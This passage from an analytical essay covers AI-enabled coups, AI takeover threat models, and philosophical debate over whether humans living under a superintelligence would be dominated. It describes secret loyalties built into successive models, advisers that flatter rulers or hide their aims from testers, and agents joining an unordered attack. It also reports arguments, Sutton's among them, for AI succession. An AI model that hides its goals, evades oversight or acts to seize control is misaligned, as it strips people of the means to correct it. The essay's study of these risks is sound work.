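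Somebody could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve the public while working for, say, the head of the company that built them. If AI did most of the company's research, he could have one generation build the same loyalty into the next, with few people in a position to notice. Davidson and colleagues say this would be very hard to do unnoticed today, because it takes a lot of technical work and the deception researchers have trained into models is basic and easy to discover. It would become easier as people left the research, and auditors would have to find a goal that somebody had deliberately hidden.

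A group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research. How much this helped would depend on the group's lead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month lead would be about as large as the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and ChatGPT.

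Power could also concentrate without a coup. A company that outgrew the rest of the economy could legally buy most of a country's resources. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, expects that laws, elections, public pressure and strikes could formally survive but stop having much effect, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In one scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting rich, while a small group decides on foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Like gradual disempowerment in the economy, this would be hard to notice because democracy would not end on any particular day.

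A dictatorship that relied on AI workers would also be harder to undo than past ones. Human supporters grow old, change their minds and quarrel over the succession. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of it.

### Would people get there before AI?

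MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger of people using AI to seize power comes earlier than the danger of an AI takeover. An AI system acting alone has to acquire money, access and legal authority, usually against resistance. A president or company head already has these and can lend them to the AI. AI that is too weak to take over a country by itself might therefore be strong enough to help someone who already has much of the power needed. Once that person controlled the country, people could not count on a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same person would control the superintelligence too.

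This is a good argument that a takeover is easier with human help, but it doesn't establish which kind will happen first. A human seizure needs someone in the right position who is willing to risk prison and AI systems that will go along with him, whereas an AI takeover needs no human plotter. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that a swarm of AI models that had escaped control could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

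The two dangers could happen together. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and communications while getting rid of the people who might have supervised it. Davidson and colleagues write that if the AI were only pretending to be loyal, the coup might last only until the AI seized power for itself.

Better alignment would reduce the danger from AI acting alone but could increase the danger from the people it obeys. Daniel Kokotajlo told Burg and Jekielek (2026), in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*, that whoever controlled an "army of superintelligences" could control the country. A method for making a superintelligence obey its operator doesn't determine who the operator should be or what they may ask for. Preventing takeover by either AI or its operators would require AI that obeys legitimate instructions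 and refuses others, but people disagree about which instructions are legitimate, especially in a constitutional crisis.

### Command without direction

A small group that seized power this way might not steer what happened next. Rulers have formal command if the systems under them treat their orders as final, but they have actual direction only if wanting something different would have changed events. For most of the period from 1192 to 1868, Japan's emperors formally appointed the shoguns, military rulers who governed in their name and decided most of what happened.

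A ruler with AI advisers could end up in a similar position without anyone disobeying him. Suppose he asks for ways to end an electricity shortage, and his advisers offer three plans, all of which give AI systems control of the grid. He picks one and they carry it out exactly. The advisers have still settled the most important question, who controls the grid, by choosing which plans to show him. He can demand a fourth plan, but only if he knows enough to suspect that one exists.

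A ruler could test his AI advisers by ordering something they oppose and seeing whether it happens. This would expose open refusal, but not advisers who obeyed only when little was at stake or who persuaded him to want what they wanted. He could also ask other AI systems for a second opinion, but if one company had built them all, they might share a flaw or a secret loyalty.

A ruler with an AI adviser could be better informed than today's dictators, whose officials often hide bad news for fear of punishment. The AI need not fear punishment, but it might still flatter him, for instance because its developers had rewarded it for pleasing users. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology. A ruler who chose his AI the same way would get an adviser that agreed with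 him, and fewer people would be left to tell him he was wrong.

His position would also depend on the loyalty of systems whose goals he couldn't read. In thirteenth-century Egypt, Sultan as-Salih Ayyub built an army of enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, because he thought they would be more loyal than his relatives and their followers. After he died, they killed his son and took the throne, and Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. An AI system need not have human ambitions, as the Mamluks did, and its developers could test it more thoroughly than any sultan could test a soldier. But a system that can hide its aims from its testers can also hide them from the person it claims to obey.

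Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran millions of copies of one to three top models, about ten minds, with values that nobody can yet specify, would decide almost everything. On this view, a company head who believed he ruled the country might be following one of those minds.

If people can't tell what goals AI systems have, a lasting human dictatorship is less likely, but this doesn't help the public. Someone plotting to seize power might hold back if he was careful, because he couldn't verify that his systems were loyal, but a reckless plotter would go ahead and might hand power to the systems by mistake.

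### Could the checks survive?

A small group can dominate everyone else only if others don't have comparable AI. Power is fairly widely spread today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of global GDP. AI has also spread. Davidson and colleagues report that four groups trained models in the most expensive class between 2000 and 2020 and that more than twenty have done so since, though they expect the number of leading projects to shrink.

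The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so two years after a company builds a leading model, others can match it with about a ninth of the computing power. According to the same paper, less wealthy groups can often reproduce leading capabilities after one to two years. If one of them releases its model openly, courts, newspapers, smaller countries and opposition parties can all use it.

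But the cost of developing a leading model rises by about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate a leading model would cost about six times as much in two years. The delay also matters more if progress accelerates. If progress were ten times faster, a group one year behind would lack advances that take ten years at today's pace. Followers might shorten the delay through spying or theft, and could use AI to speed up their own research, but they would have to catch up much faster than they do now just to keep the gap from widening.

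Access to the same model also doesn't give people equal power, because some can run far more copies of it than others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of a system that uses as much computation as a human brain. A newspaper that could run a hundred copies of the same model could use them to check a budget or investigate a minister, but it could not match a million copies working on strategy for the other side. Spreading access to models protects people better where a small amount of good work can achieve a lot, as it often can in exposing wrongdoing.

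AI could strengthen the institutions that hold rulers to account. For example, an auditor could have AI read every contract a ministry signs and pick out the suspicious ones. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could use AI to contest an eviction, and a member of parliament could get an independent analysis of a bill overnight. *Building Political Superintelligence* argues that politicians, protesters and enthusiasts for faster development all fail to offer a positive vision of how AI could strengthen democracy and keep people free. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect users in a competitive market to favour honest and reliable models.

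These uses would mainly help people know what their government is doing and choose among alternatives. They would do less to make the government carry out those choices. A court with excellent AI could write a flawless ruling against a president, but somebody would still have to enforce it. If the president's machines did the enforcing, the court would need some power over the machines or whoever supplied them. So AI could greatly improve democratic institutions while the human cooperation behind them disappeared, and the improvement might make that loss harder to see.

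### Who gains from the warnings

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that the fear of superintelligence itself helps to concentrate power. He points out that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems. By describing the danger as enormous and the technology as inevitable, company leaders present themselves as the only responsible guardians. This helps them attract investment and resist regulation, and makes public debate seem optional.

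He also argues that distant catastrophes draw attention away from present harms. Even without superintelligence, software already tells Amazon's warehouse workers where to walk and monitors their breaks, and governments use face recognition to identify protesters. An August 2026 essay in Common Dreams goes further and argues that the feared catastrophe already exists as machine intelligence owned and directed by a small class of men.

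O'Sullivan is persuasive about incentives, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI against the wishes of a board that was supposed to put humanity first is a good example. But a company can profit from a true warning, and many of the people who give such warnings also want governments to restrain the companies, which counts against the idea that the warnings only serve the industry. O'Sullivan also says little about whether AI will become capable enough to do what these people fear. He notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, which is a reason to distrust confident dates but isn't evidence that the systems will stop improving.

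The two sides also agree on more than O'Sullivan's tone suggests. Like O'Sullivan, Carvalho (2025) complains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks, but he thinks AI's effects may be unlike those of any earlier automation. Davidson and colleagues take superintelligence seriously and worry about the same executives as O'Sullivan does.

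They disagree most about how to respond to the sense of emergency. Someone who mainly fears that an AI system will escape control might want a single secure government project, run by a few trusted people with as little outside access as possible. O'Sullivan would see this as the power grab that the warnings had prepared people to accept. Davidson and colleagues partly agree. They say such a project would make a coup easier, and they advise governments to avoid it unless they need it to reduce other risks. Secrecy and central control might keep a dangerous system away from terrorists and hostile states, but they would also remove many of the people who could refuse to help the system's owners.

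## What separates being dominated from being a passenger?

A small group or an AI system that gained the power to run people's lives might use it kindly. People could have homes, medicine and free time while others made every important decision. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, these people could still be unfree, because freedom depends on what the powerful could do to them as well as on what the powerful do.

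### The kindly master

Pettit revived an idea from ancient Rome, where being free meant not having a "boss", as he told the magazine Persuasion. He says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere at will in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is "at will" when the person subject to it doesn't control it, even if it is predictable and well meant.

The usual example is a master who has the legal right to whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses it to test the more familiar idea of freedom as non-interference, which holds that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. By that standard, the slaves are fairly free, and freer than a cruel master's slaves. A slave even becomes freer as he gets better at keeping his master happy. Pettit and other "republicans",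 as philosophers call people with his view of freedom, reject these conclusions because the kindly master can still do what he likes with his slaves, even though they are better off than the cruel master's.

Countries can be in the same position. Suppose an empire gives a colony no vote but rarely interferes with it. The colonists then win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. The colonists now face more interference, but most people would say they are freer. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about the American colonies, which Britain governed lightly, when he argued that the power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

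Interference can also occur without domination. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she asks for them that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on terms that she set and can change. Pettit thinks a state can likewise interfere with its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it.

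### What protects a real passenger

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell warned that people could become passengers on a cruise ship run by machines, on a cruise that never ends. Much earlier, Plato's *Republic* compared the state to a ship and argued that someone who understands navigation should steer it. The political theorist Michael Walzer replied to Plato in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that passengers entrust themselves to a navigator only after deciding where they want to go.

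In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking in which everyone got off unharmed after a few traumatic days, they should refuse to board whatever the odds. So it matters whether life under a friendly superintelligence would be more like an ordinary flight or that hijacking.

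During an ordinary flight, a passenger has almost no control. She can't enter the cockpit or fly the plane, and the captain can have her restrained if she endangers others. The constraints that keep the captain from dominating her are mostly outside the plane or apply before and after the flight.

| Protection | On an ordinary flight | With a superintelligence in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the destination | She buys a ticket to a particular city | People might choose a goal at the start, perhaps only once |
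| Licensing | An authority tests pilots and can ground them | People might be unable to test the system properly or remove it |
| Supervision | A co-pilot and air traffic controllers can spot mistakes | Other AI systems could help, unless they sided with it |
| Claims afterwards | A court can make the airline pay | A court could rule, but might need the system to enforce the ruling |
| Getting off | The flight ends, and she can take a train next time | There might be no end and nowhere else to go |
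| Shared danger | A crash would probably kill the pilot too | The system might survive a disaster that killed people |

Of the choices a passenger has, people are most likely to keep the choice of destination, because they train the system and can try to give it a goal. But a passenger who picks the wrong city can fly home. If people chose a goal only once and the system pursued it indefinitely, they could not correct a mistake, and they would also be choosing for everyone born later.

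Being able to get off is the hardest protection to replace, and perhaps the most valuable, because a passenger who can leave doesn't need to understand the pilot or overpower him. Frank Lovett, another leading republican, made a related point about jobs in earlier work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). If a worker can easily find another job just as good, her boss probably has too little power over her to dominate her. People would have a comparable way out of a superintelligence's care only if they could live decently somewhere it didn't run and it couldn't stop them from going there.

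### Two questions

People can lose their say without coming under a master, and a master may still let them vote on many things. The table therefore applies two separate questions to four scenarios from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and to some other cases: can anyone or anything interfere with people at will, and do people keep a say in where they are going or a way out?

| Case | Can anything interfere at will? | Do people keep a say or a way out? | Result |
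|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | No, the law limits the crew | Yes | Neither dominated nor without a say |
| Job with a boss who can fire anyone, but with equally good jobs nearby | Yes, within the job | Yes, they can leave | Little or no domination |
| Benevolent dictator: an AI runs society under strict rules that most people like | Yes, the AI | Only among the ways of life it permits | Dominated passengers |
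| Protector god: a hidden AI makes people happier while letting them feel in charge | Yes, the AI | Only while the AI lets them | Dominated passengers who may not know it |
| Zookeeper: an AI keeps some people like animals in a zoo | Yes, the AI | No | Dominated passengers, and miserable |
| Enslaved god: people confine a superintelligence and use it | Yes, whoever commands it, unless others can check them | The commanders do; others do only if the commanders answer to them | Depends on who can check the commanders |
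| Drift: competition among many systems sets the course, with no ruler | Perhaps not | No | Passengers, possibly without a master |

The answers are almost the same for the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper, although nearly everyone would rather live under the dictator. Tegmark's dictator divides the world into sectors for different ways of life, such as art, religion or pleasure, and people can move between them. But they can't leave its rule or build a rival to it, so they can choose only among the options it provides.

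The protector god is like the empire that leaves its colony alone. People could hold elections and carry out the results for centuries without the AI ever needing to object. But they could decide only what the AI was willing to allow, and they might never find out that this limit existed.

Drift is the only future in the table in which people could lose their say without coming under a master. If drift turns out to involve domination too, "passenger" may just be a milder word for someone with a kind master.

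### Is a small enough risk as good as freedom?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that Pettit has found a separate kind of freedom. They hold the pure negative view, which Moen defends against Pettit. On this view, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her from doing it. Another person's unused power over her doesn't by itself make her less free, but it usually makes interference more likely. In a passage quoted in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Carter says that dominated people can be seen as less free for this reason, even if nobody interferes with them.

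Carter and Kramer also count combinations of actions. Suppose the flattering slave can visit his sister or insult his master, but can't do both because the master would lock him up after the insult. He has lost the option of doing both, even if he never tries and the master never locks anybody up. That loss explains much of what seems wrong with his position without appealing to domination.

The two views conflict when the master is extremely reliable. Suppose a democracy wrongly imprisons one person in 10,000 each year, and a kind superintelligence would wrongly imprison one in a million. If nothing else differed, people would be freer under the superintelligence according to the pure negative view. Pettit replies that having a very kind master is one way to make interference unlikely, but it is still having a master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans want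 to make him "less of a master", which means reducing his power or people's dependence on him.

This reply shows that the two views recommend different things, but it does less to show that they differ about freedom rather than, say, dignity or equality. Harbour's *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma. Pettit could escape it by conceding that domination doesn't limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. People who welcomed a friendly superintelligence could then count as free under it.

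Pettit's standard is more useful in practice when a system's goals are opaque, whoever is right about the meaning of freedom. To apply the probability standard, people would have to know how likely the system was to turn against them, and they can't reliably learn that from its behaviour. Pettit's standard depends instead on what the system could do if it wanted to, which is often easier to find out. For example, people can check whether it controls the power grid and whether anyone else could run the grid without it.

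An average risk also doesn't show whether anyone would be left to correct a mistake. In a world of 8 billion people, a yearly risk of one in a million could mean that the system wrongly imprisons about 8,000 people every year. Their families could complain, and somebody might correct the fault. The same risk to each person could also mean a one-in-a-million chance each year that the system imprisons everyone, leaving nobody outside to object.

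### Could people reasonably accept a master?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to AI in 2023. By Luck's account, Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still be able to interfere with people at will, so it would dominate them, and people should therefore not want one to exist. Sparrow was criticizing a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that machines might keep people as pets "if we're lucky".

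Luck replies that the same argument applies to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in people's lives, and they couldn't control his interference or overthrow him. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should then hope that God doesn't exist, but many people hope that he does. Luck suggests that these people can reject the premise that people should want to be completely free.

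Luck imagines a future in which technology has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their superintelligence is able to act against their interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is plainly better, so people should want what he calls optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something is able to stop them for the right reasons. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children adequate care and intimacy without some power to dominate them.

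The comparison with God assumes that the hardest part is already solved. A perfectly good God is good by definition, but developers would have to make a superintelligence good and then find out whether they had succeeded. Luck himself isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of master. Parents' power also differs from a superintelligence's because the law limits it and it largely ends when children grow up.

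His example of the aliens is harder to answer. People could tell a superintelligence in advance to stop them from starting such a war, as Andrea told Bob to keep the keys, and it would then be interfering on their own terms. But if they could cancel the instruction at 24 hours' notice, a humanity bent on conquest would give notice and attack the next day. If they could never cancel it, the superintelligence would dominate them.

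### Can a market dominate anyone?

On the standard republican view, only agents can dominate. A storm can ruin a farmer, but it doesn't dominate her. If many AI systems competed and nobody directed the result, people might be in the farmer's position, with no say in what happened but not dominated by anyone.

Unlike the weather, markets are something people made and could have made differently. Nineteenth-century American labour reformers argued that a worker could leave any particular boss but had to work for some boss, because a few people owned the land and tools. On William Clare Roberts's reading, Karl Marx went further and thought that markets dominate capitalists too. A factory owner who would rather make something less profitable has to give way to competitors who put profit first. He can beat them only by competing better, which strengthens the market he objects to. An owner who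 wanted to keep people in charge of her firm might face the same pressure from firms run by AI.

*Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), by Rafeeq Hasan, argues that institutions themselves dominate, so that slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. Pettit and Lovett reply that institutions give power to agents, who then do the dominating.

Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, takes a position between these two. In his example, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. If she fell in by bad luck, the domination is only between the two of them. If someone is pushing only women into pits, the domination is structural, even if the person pushing them isn't the one who profits. Vrousalis calls this third party a regulator, and says that a role or a social norm can also be one. He denies both that structures dominate and that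 dominators need a shared plan.

This account fits AI well. Suppose every large employer uses the same hiring software, and it rejects a woman for reasons no one can explain. A small firm that doesn't use the software offers her a job at a miserable wage because the owner knows she has no alternative. The software put her in the pit, and the owner is the man who found her there. So a world without a ruler could still contain many small masters. People would be passengers without a master only if no one could exploit their dependence.

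The remedy depends on which of these accounts is right. If the agents are the problem, people can restrain or replace them. But if the problem is the institution, replacing every boss, or every AI system, could still leave the new ones doing the same things.

### Can a swarm of AI systems dominate?

The systems might also combine. Republican theorists already face a puzzle about groups of people, because for almost anything a person wants to do, some group of others could prevent it by acting together. If that alone counted as domination, nobody could ever escape it.

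In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Lovett's answer depends on how ready the group is to act. The students in a typical classroom could drive out their professor, but none of them can expect the others to join in, so the professor needn't worry. But when a homeless man enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, each diner can count on the others and the staff to help throw him out, even though the diners have made no plan. Lovett calls such people a latent team, meaning they have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to.

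AI agents could be more like the diners than the students. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. Copies of one model tend to respond alike and can exchange thousands of messages in the time it takes people to call a meeting. So a swarm could dominate people before any of its members intended to harm them, as long as the members could readily act together if they came to intend it.

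The same puzzle affects people trying to stay in charge. Thomas Simpson argues that republicans can't have both of the things they want, which are laws that robustly protect each individual and a people able to control the state as a team. He argues that a team strong enough to control the state could dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit reject this charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. A superintelligence under democratic control would make Simpson's objection more pressing, since a majority that commanded one could do far more to a minority than any majority can today.

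### Can an AI be a master?

Lovett requires a dominator to have a general ability to act intentionally on beliefs and desires, and some researchers doubt that current AI systems have goals in any strong sense. If an AI system isn't an agent, somebody else may still use it to dominate people. Algorithms in some warehouses set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall behind, and the workers typically can't contest the decisions. The company that owns the algorithms could change them, so on the standard view the company dominates the workers.

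Some philosophers already apply Pettit's theory to today's software. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that some AI systems dominate citizens even though they seem fairly innocent, because people increasingly depend on such systems for basic liberties. *Digital Domination* (2025) is about advertising and social media algorithms, which can influence people without their noticing and which people have little power over. But companies or governments control these systems, while a superintelligence might not be under anyone's control.

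Sparrow suggests that an AI hardwired never to want to harm people might not be a real agent. Luck replies that most people can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them any less of an agent. If Luck is right, developers could in principle limit what a superintelligence is able to want, and it would still be an agent.

Whether such a system adapts to what people do may matter more to them than whether it counts as an agent. Unlike a flood, a superintelligence might spare people who flatter it and look for another way round when they build a wall. People would then have reason to please it and hide their plans from it, whether or not it had desires in a philosopher's sense. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look others in the eye without reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire. People could fail a version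 of this test with a machine even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it was an agent.

Dorothea Gädeke thinks domination requires more than the power to interfere. She argues that a mugger who makes his victim hand over her money dominates her only if laws and customs also give her a lower standing. On this view, an AI that had just seized control by force would be more like a mugger, while one that the law entitled to overrule people would dominate them. A handover could therefore be a clearer case of domination than a takeover, even if everyone had agreed to it and came to think of it as natural.

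### What good treatment cannot show

Suppose people have lived comfortably under a superintelligence for fifty years. Before it took charge, they thought there was a 40% chance that it was bound, meaning it couldn't mistreat them even if it wanted to. They gave a 30% chance that it could mistreat them but was kind, 20% that it could and was waiting for a better moment, and 10% that it was openly hostile. Fifty good years rule out open hostility. If the other three possibilities would all have led to good treatment for that long, their chances rise to about 44%, 33% and 22%.

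The chance that people have a master has therefore fallen only from 60% to 56%. Good treatment is some evidence that the system's goals aren't terrible, but it is almost no evidence about whether people are secure.

Pettit would say that a superintelligence dominates people if it can do as it likes with them, even when they can read its goals perfectly and know them to be good. Knowing the goals would still matter a great deal, because it would let people judge whether the chance of interference was low, which would matter to Carter and Kramer, and whether the system was a master they could accept, which would matter to Luck. They couldn't judge either if the goals were opaque.

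So if one AI system, or a group of systems that can act together, has overwhelming power, a comfortable passenger is just someone with a kind master. The two differ only if something other than the AI's goodwill limits what it can do.

Public rules might be enough to prevent domination. In his earlier work, Lovett held that power isn't arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably constrain it. He imagined a ruling group that agreed to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules would still be unfair, but the group would no longer dominate the others. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence bound in this way wouldn't dominate the people living under it, even though they would have no say. Pettit would disagree, since he thinks people escape domination only if they share control of the power over them.

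Even on Lovett's view, somebody or something has to enforce the rules. If the superintelligence kept them only because it chose to, they would amount to a promise. Pettit counts an internal restraint only if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. People couldn't tell from outside whether a system was unable to break a rule or had just never wanted to, so they would need a check that doesn't depend on reading the system's goals.

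Republican institutions are designed for rulers whose characters nobody can be sure of. In his 2003 entry on *Republicanism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit lists limited terms of office, divided powers, official reasons that people can challenge, and citizens who watch the government and contest its abuses. Each limits what a bad ruler could do, so people have some protection without having to find out whether the ruler is good.

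The best evidence would also be about power. People could check who controls the power stations, whether different developers built the systems meant to check one another, and whether any engineers can still do the work themselves. They could also refuse one of the system's recommendations, or run a city's water supply without it for a week, and see what happens. A system waiting for a chance to take control could cooperate with all of this. But trained engineers and working hand pumps are harder to fake than goodwill, and people would still have them if the system stopped cooperating.

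## Would well-treated passengers have lost anything that matters?

Suppose everyone knows that the superintelligence is kind and will stay kind. People live long, healthy lives among friends. When they complain, the system listens and usually puts things right. It also makes all the main decisions, and nobody can overrule it. Pettit would say it still dominates them, since it could interfere with them at will. But if it never mistreats anyone, what are these people missing?

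### If only welfare counts

Some philosophers think that only welfare, or how well each person's life goes for her, matters in itself. On this view, elections, like sewers, are useful because they prevent misery, and nobody should mind replacing them with something that prevents more of it. The passengers would lose only whatever enjoyment they got from governing themselves.

The enjoyment people get from taking part in government may be small. In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found, from interviews with about 6,000 people in Switzerland, that those in cantons with more direct democracy were more satisfied with their lives. Foreign residents, who live under the same laws but can't vote on them, seemed to benefit less, which suggests that taking part is itself enjoyable. But when other economists took language and religion into account, they found no robust link between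 direct democracy and satisfaction. A kind superintelligence could also leave people to run their own towns and schools, which might be the part of government they enjoy most.

If welfare is just contentment, well-treated passengers lose little. But a system able to alter people's desires could then provide welfare by making them content with very little. Many philosophers count achievement and running one's own life as parts of welfare. On their view, a handover could make people worse off even if everybody felt fine.

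### Nozick's machines

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that feeling fine isn't all that matters. Nozick imagines a machine that gives people any experience they like. A user floats in a tank with electrodes in her brain and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected people to refuse to plug in because they want to actually do these things and to be in contact with reality.

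Unlike someone in the tank, the passengers have real friends and medicine that cures their diseases. The world goes well, and all they lack is having decided how it should go. Their case is closer to another of Nozick's examples, the "result machine", which brings about in the world whatever result its user would have produced. A campaigner against poverty could press a button and poverty would end. Nozick found such machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. That is a weaker complaint than the one about the tank, since most campaigners would surely press the button.

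In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested Nozick's intuition by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. Roughly half preferred to stay, even among those told that they were rich artists in the outside world. So people may resist plugging in partly because they are attached to the life they know. The same attachment could make a handover look worse to people who govern themselves today, and better to people born after it.

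In politics, too, each person has only a small share in decisions. A single vote among a hundred million almost never decides anything, so an ordinary citizen would lose hardly any personal influence if AIs took over. But she would lose her place in a group that decides, and so would every other citizen, even if the AIs decided well.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, values self-government above good results. In a statement quoted by Zvi, he says that people have defended autocracy since ancient Greece by claiming it makes better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. The parallel is close but not exact, because an autocrat is one person placed above others, and a superintelligence need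 not be.

### Purpose in a solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do with themselves if technology could do everything for them and they had solved their political problems too. He distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In the shallow kind, machines take the jobs and people spend their time on hobbies and children. In the deep kind, the reasons for many hobbies disappear as well. There is less point in going to the gym if a pill keeps everyone fit, or in studying if a machine can put knowledge straight into people's brains. A robot might even be better than a parent at bringing up her child.

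Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with clubs, so having a machine carry it there wouldn't achieve that purpose. Other purposes come from ties to other people. For example, if a man wants his daughter to give a speech at his birthday, nobody else can give it in her place.

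Self-government looks similar, since a machine can't make it true that people decided for themselves. But if the superintelligence stepped in whenever people were about to choose badly, their parliament would resemble golf, with rules and winners but nothing important at stake. Golfers don't mind this because they know they are playing a game, but members of a parliament who found it out might well stop attending. Bostrom gives good reasons to think that individual lives could have a purpose in such a world, but he assumes that politics is already solved, so he doesn't settle whether people would lose something by no longer governing together.

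### How people stand toward one another

Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, value democracy for the relations it creates between people. Kolodny argues that people object to being ruled because it places them beneath somebody else, and that equal votes prevent this. By this standard a handover has an advantage, because no person would rule over any other. A tenant at the mercy of a corrupt housing official today might have a higher standing among people once the official had no power.

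But voters also have to deal with one another. Residents who want a bypass must persuade their neighbours, and may learn whose farm it would cut in half. If a superintelligence decided, each side could submit its wishes and wait. They would still be equals, but neither would need to persuade the other. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, adds that people who expect machines to take all the work have no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

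Many people seem to care about this. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which AI does almost all paid work. According to *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, most valued the dignity and purpose of a job, and respondents generally preferred guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income. A kind superintelligence could provide jobs, but they might not provide dignity if everyone knew the superintelligence could do them better.

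### Who would accept a handover

The blogger Scott Alexander separates two views in *Against Against Handover*, an essay from October 2026. Successionists want AI to succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AI might serve them best by being in charge. Alexander rejects successionism but finds handoverism plausible.

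Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, accepts succession more readily. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for it and not to resist it. He argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody can speak for humanity as a whole or make everyone agree on how to run the world. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence functions and to continue past the human level. He also thinks the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humans as they are now. In his view, people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and take pride in them.

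If Sutton is right, the passengers may have lost a great deal, but something more important has gained. His argument leaves room for doubt, because showing that an outcome is coming doesn't show that it is good. Parents can also be proud of a brilliant child without giving her control of their lives. And if nobody can speak for humanity, as his first premise implies, then a handover can't have humanity's consent.

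Others accept a handover reluctantly. Someone who builds AI at a large company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's personal estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams thinks that Amodei's writing, and more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders, point to sympathy for the idea. Anthropic says the opposite, and a spokesperson cited in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

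Alexandr Wang of Meta argued against a handover in a long post in November 2026. He expects AI to speed up nearly every field "beyond what humans can understand or monitor", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He also criticises a belief he finds common in the industry, that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is to make it safely, calling it "lazy thinking", according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. That belief is close to Sutton's second and third steps.

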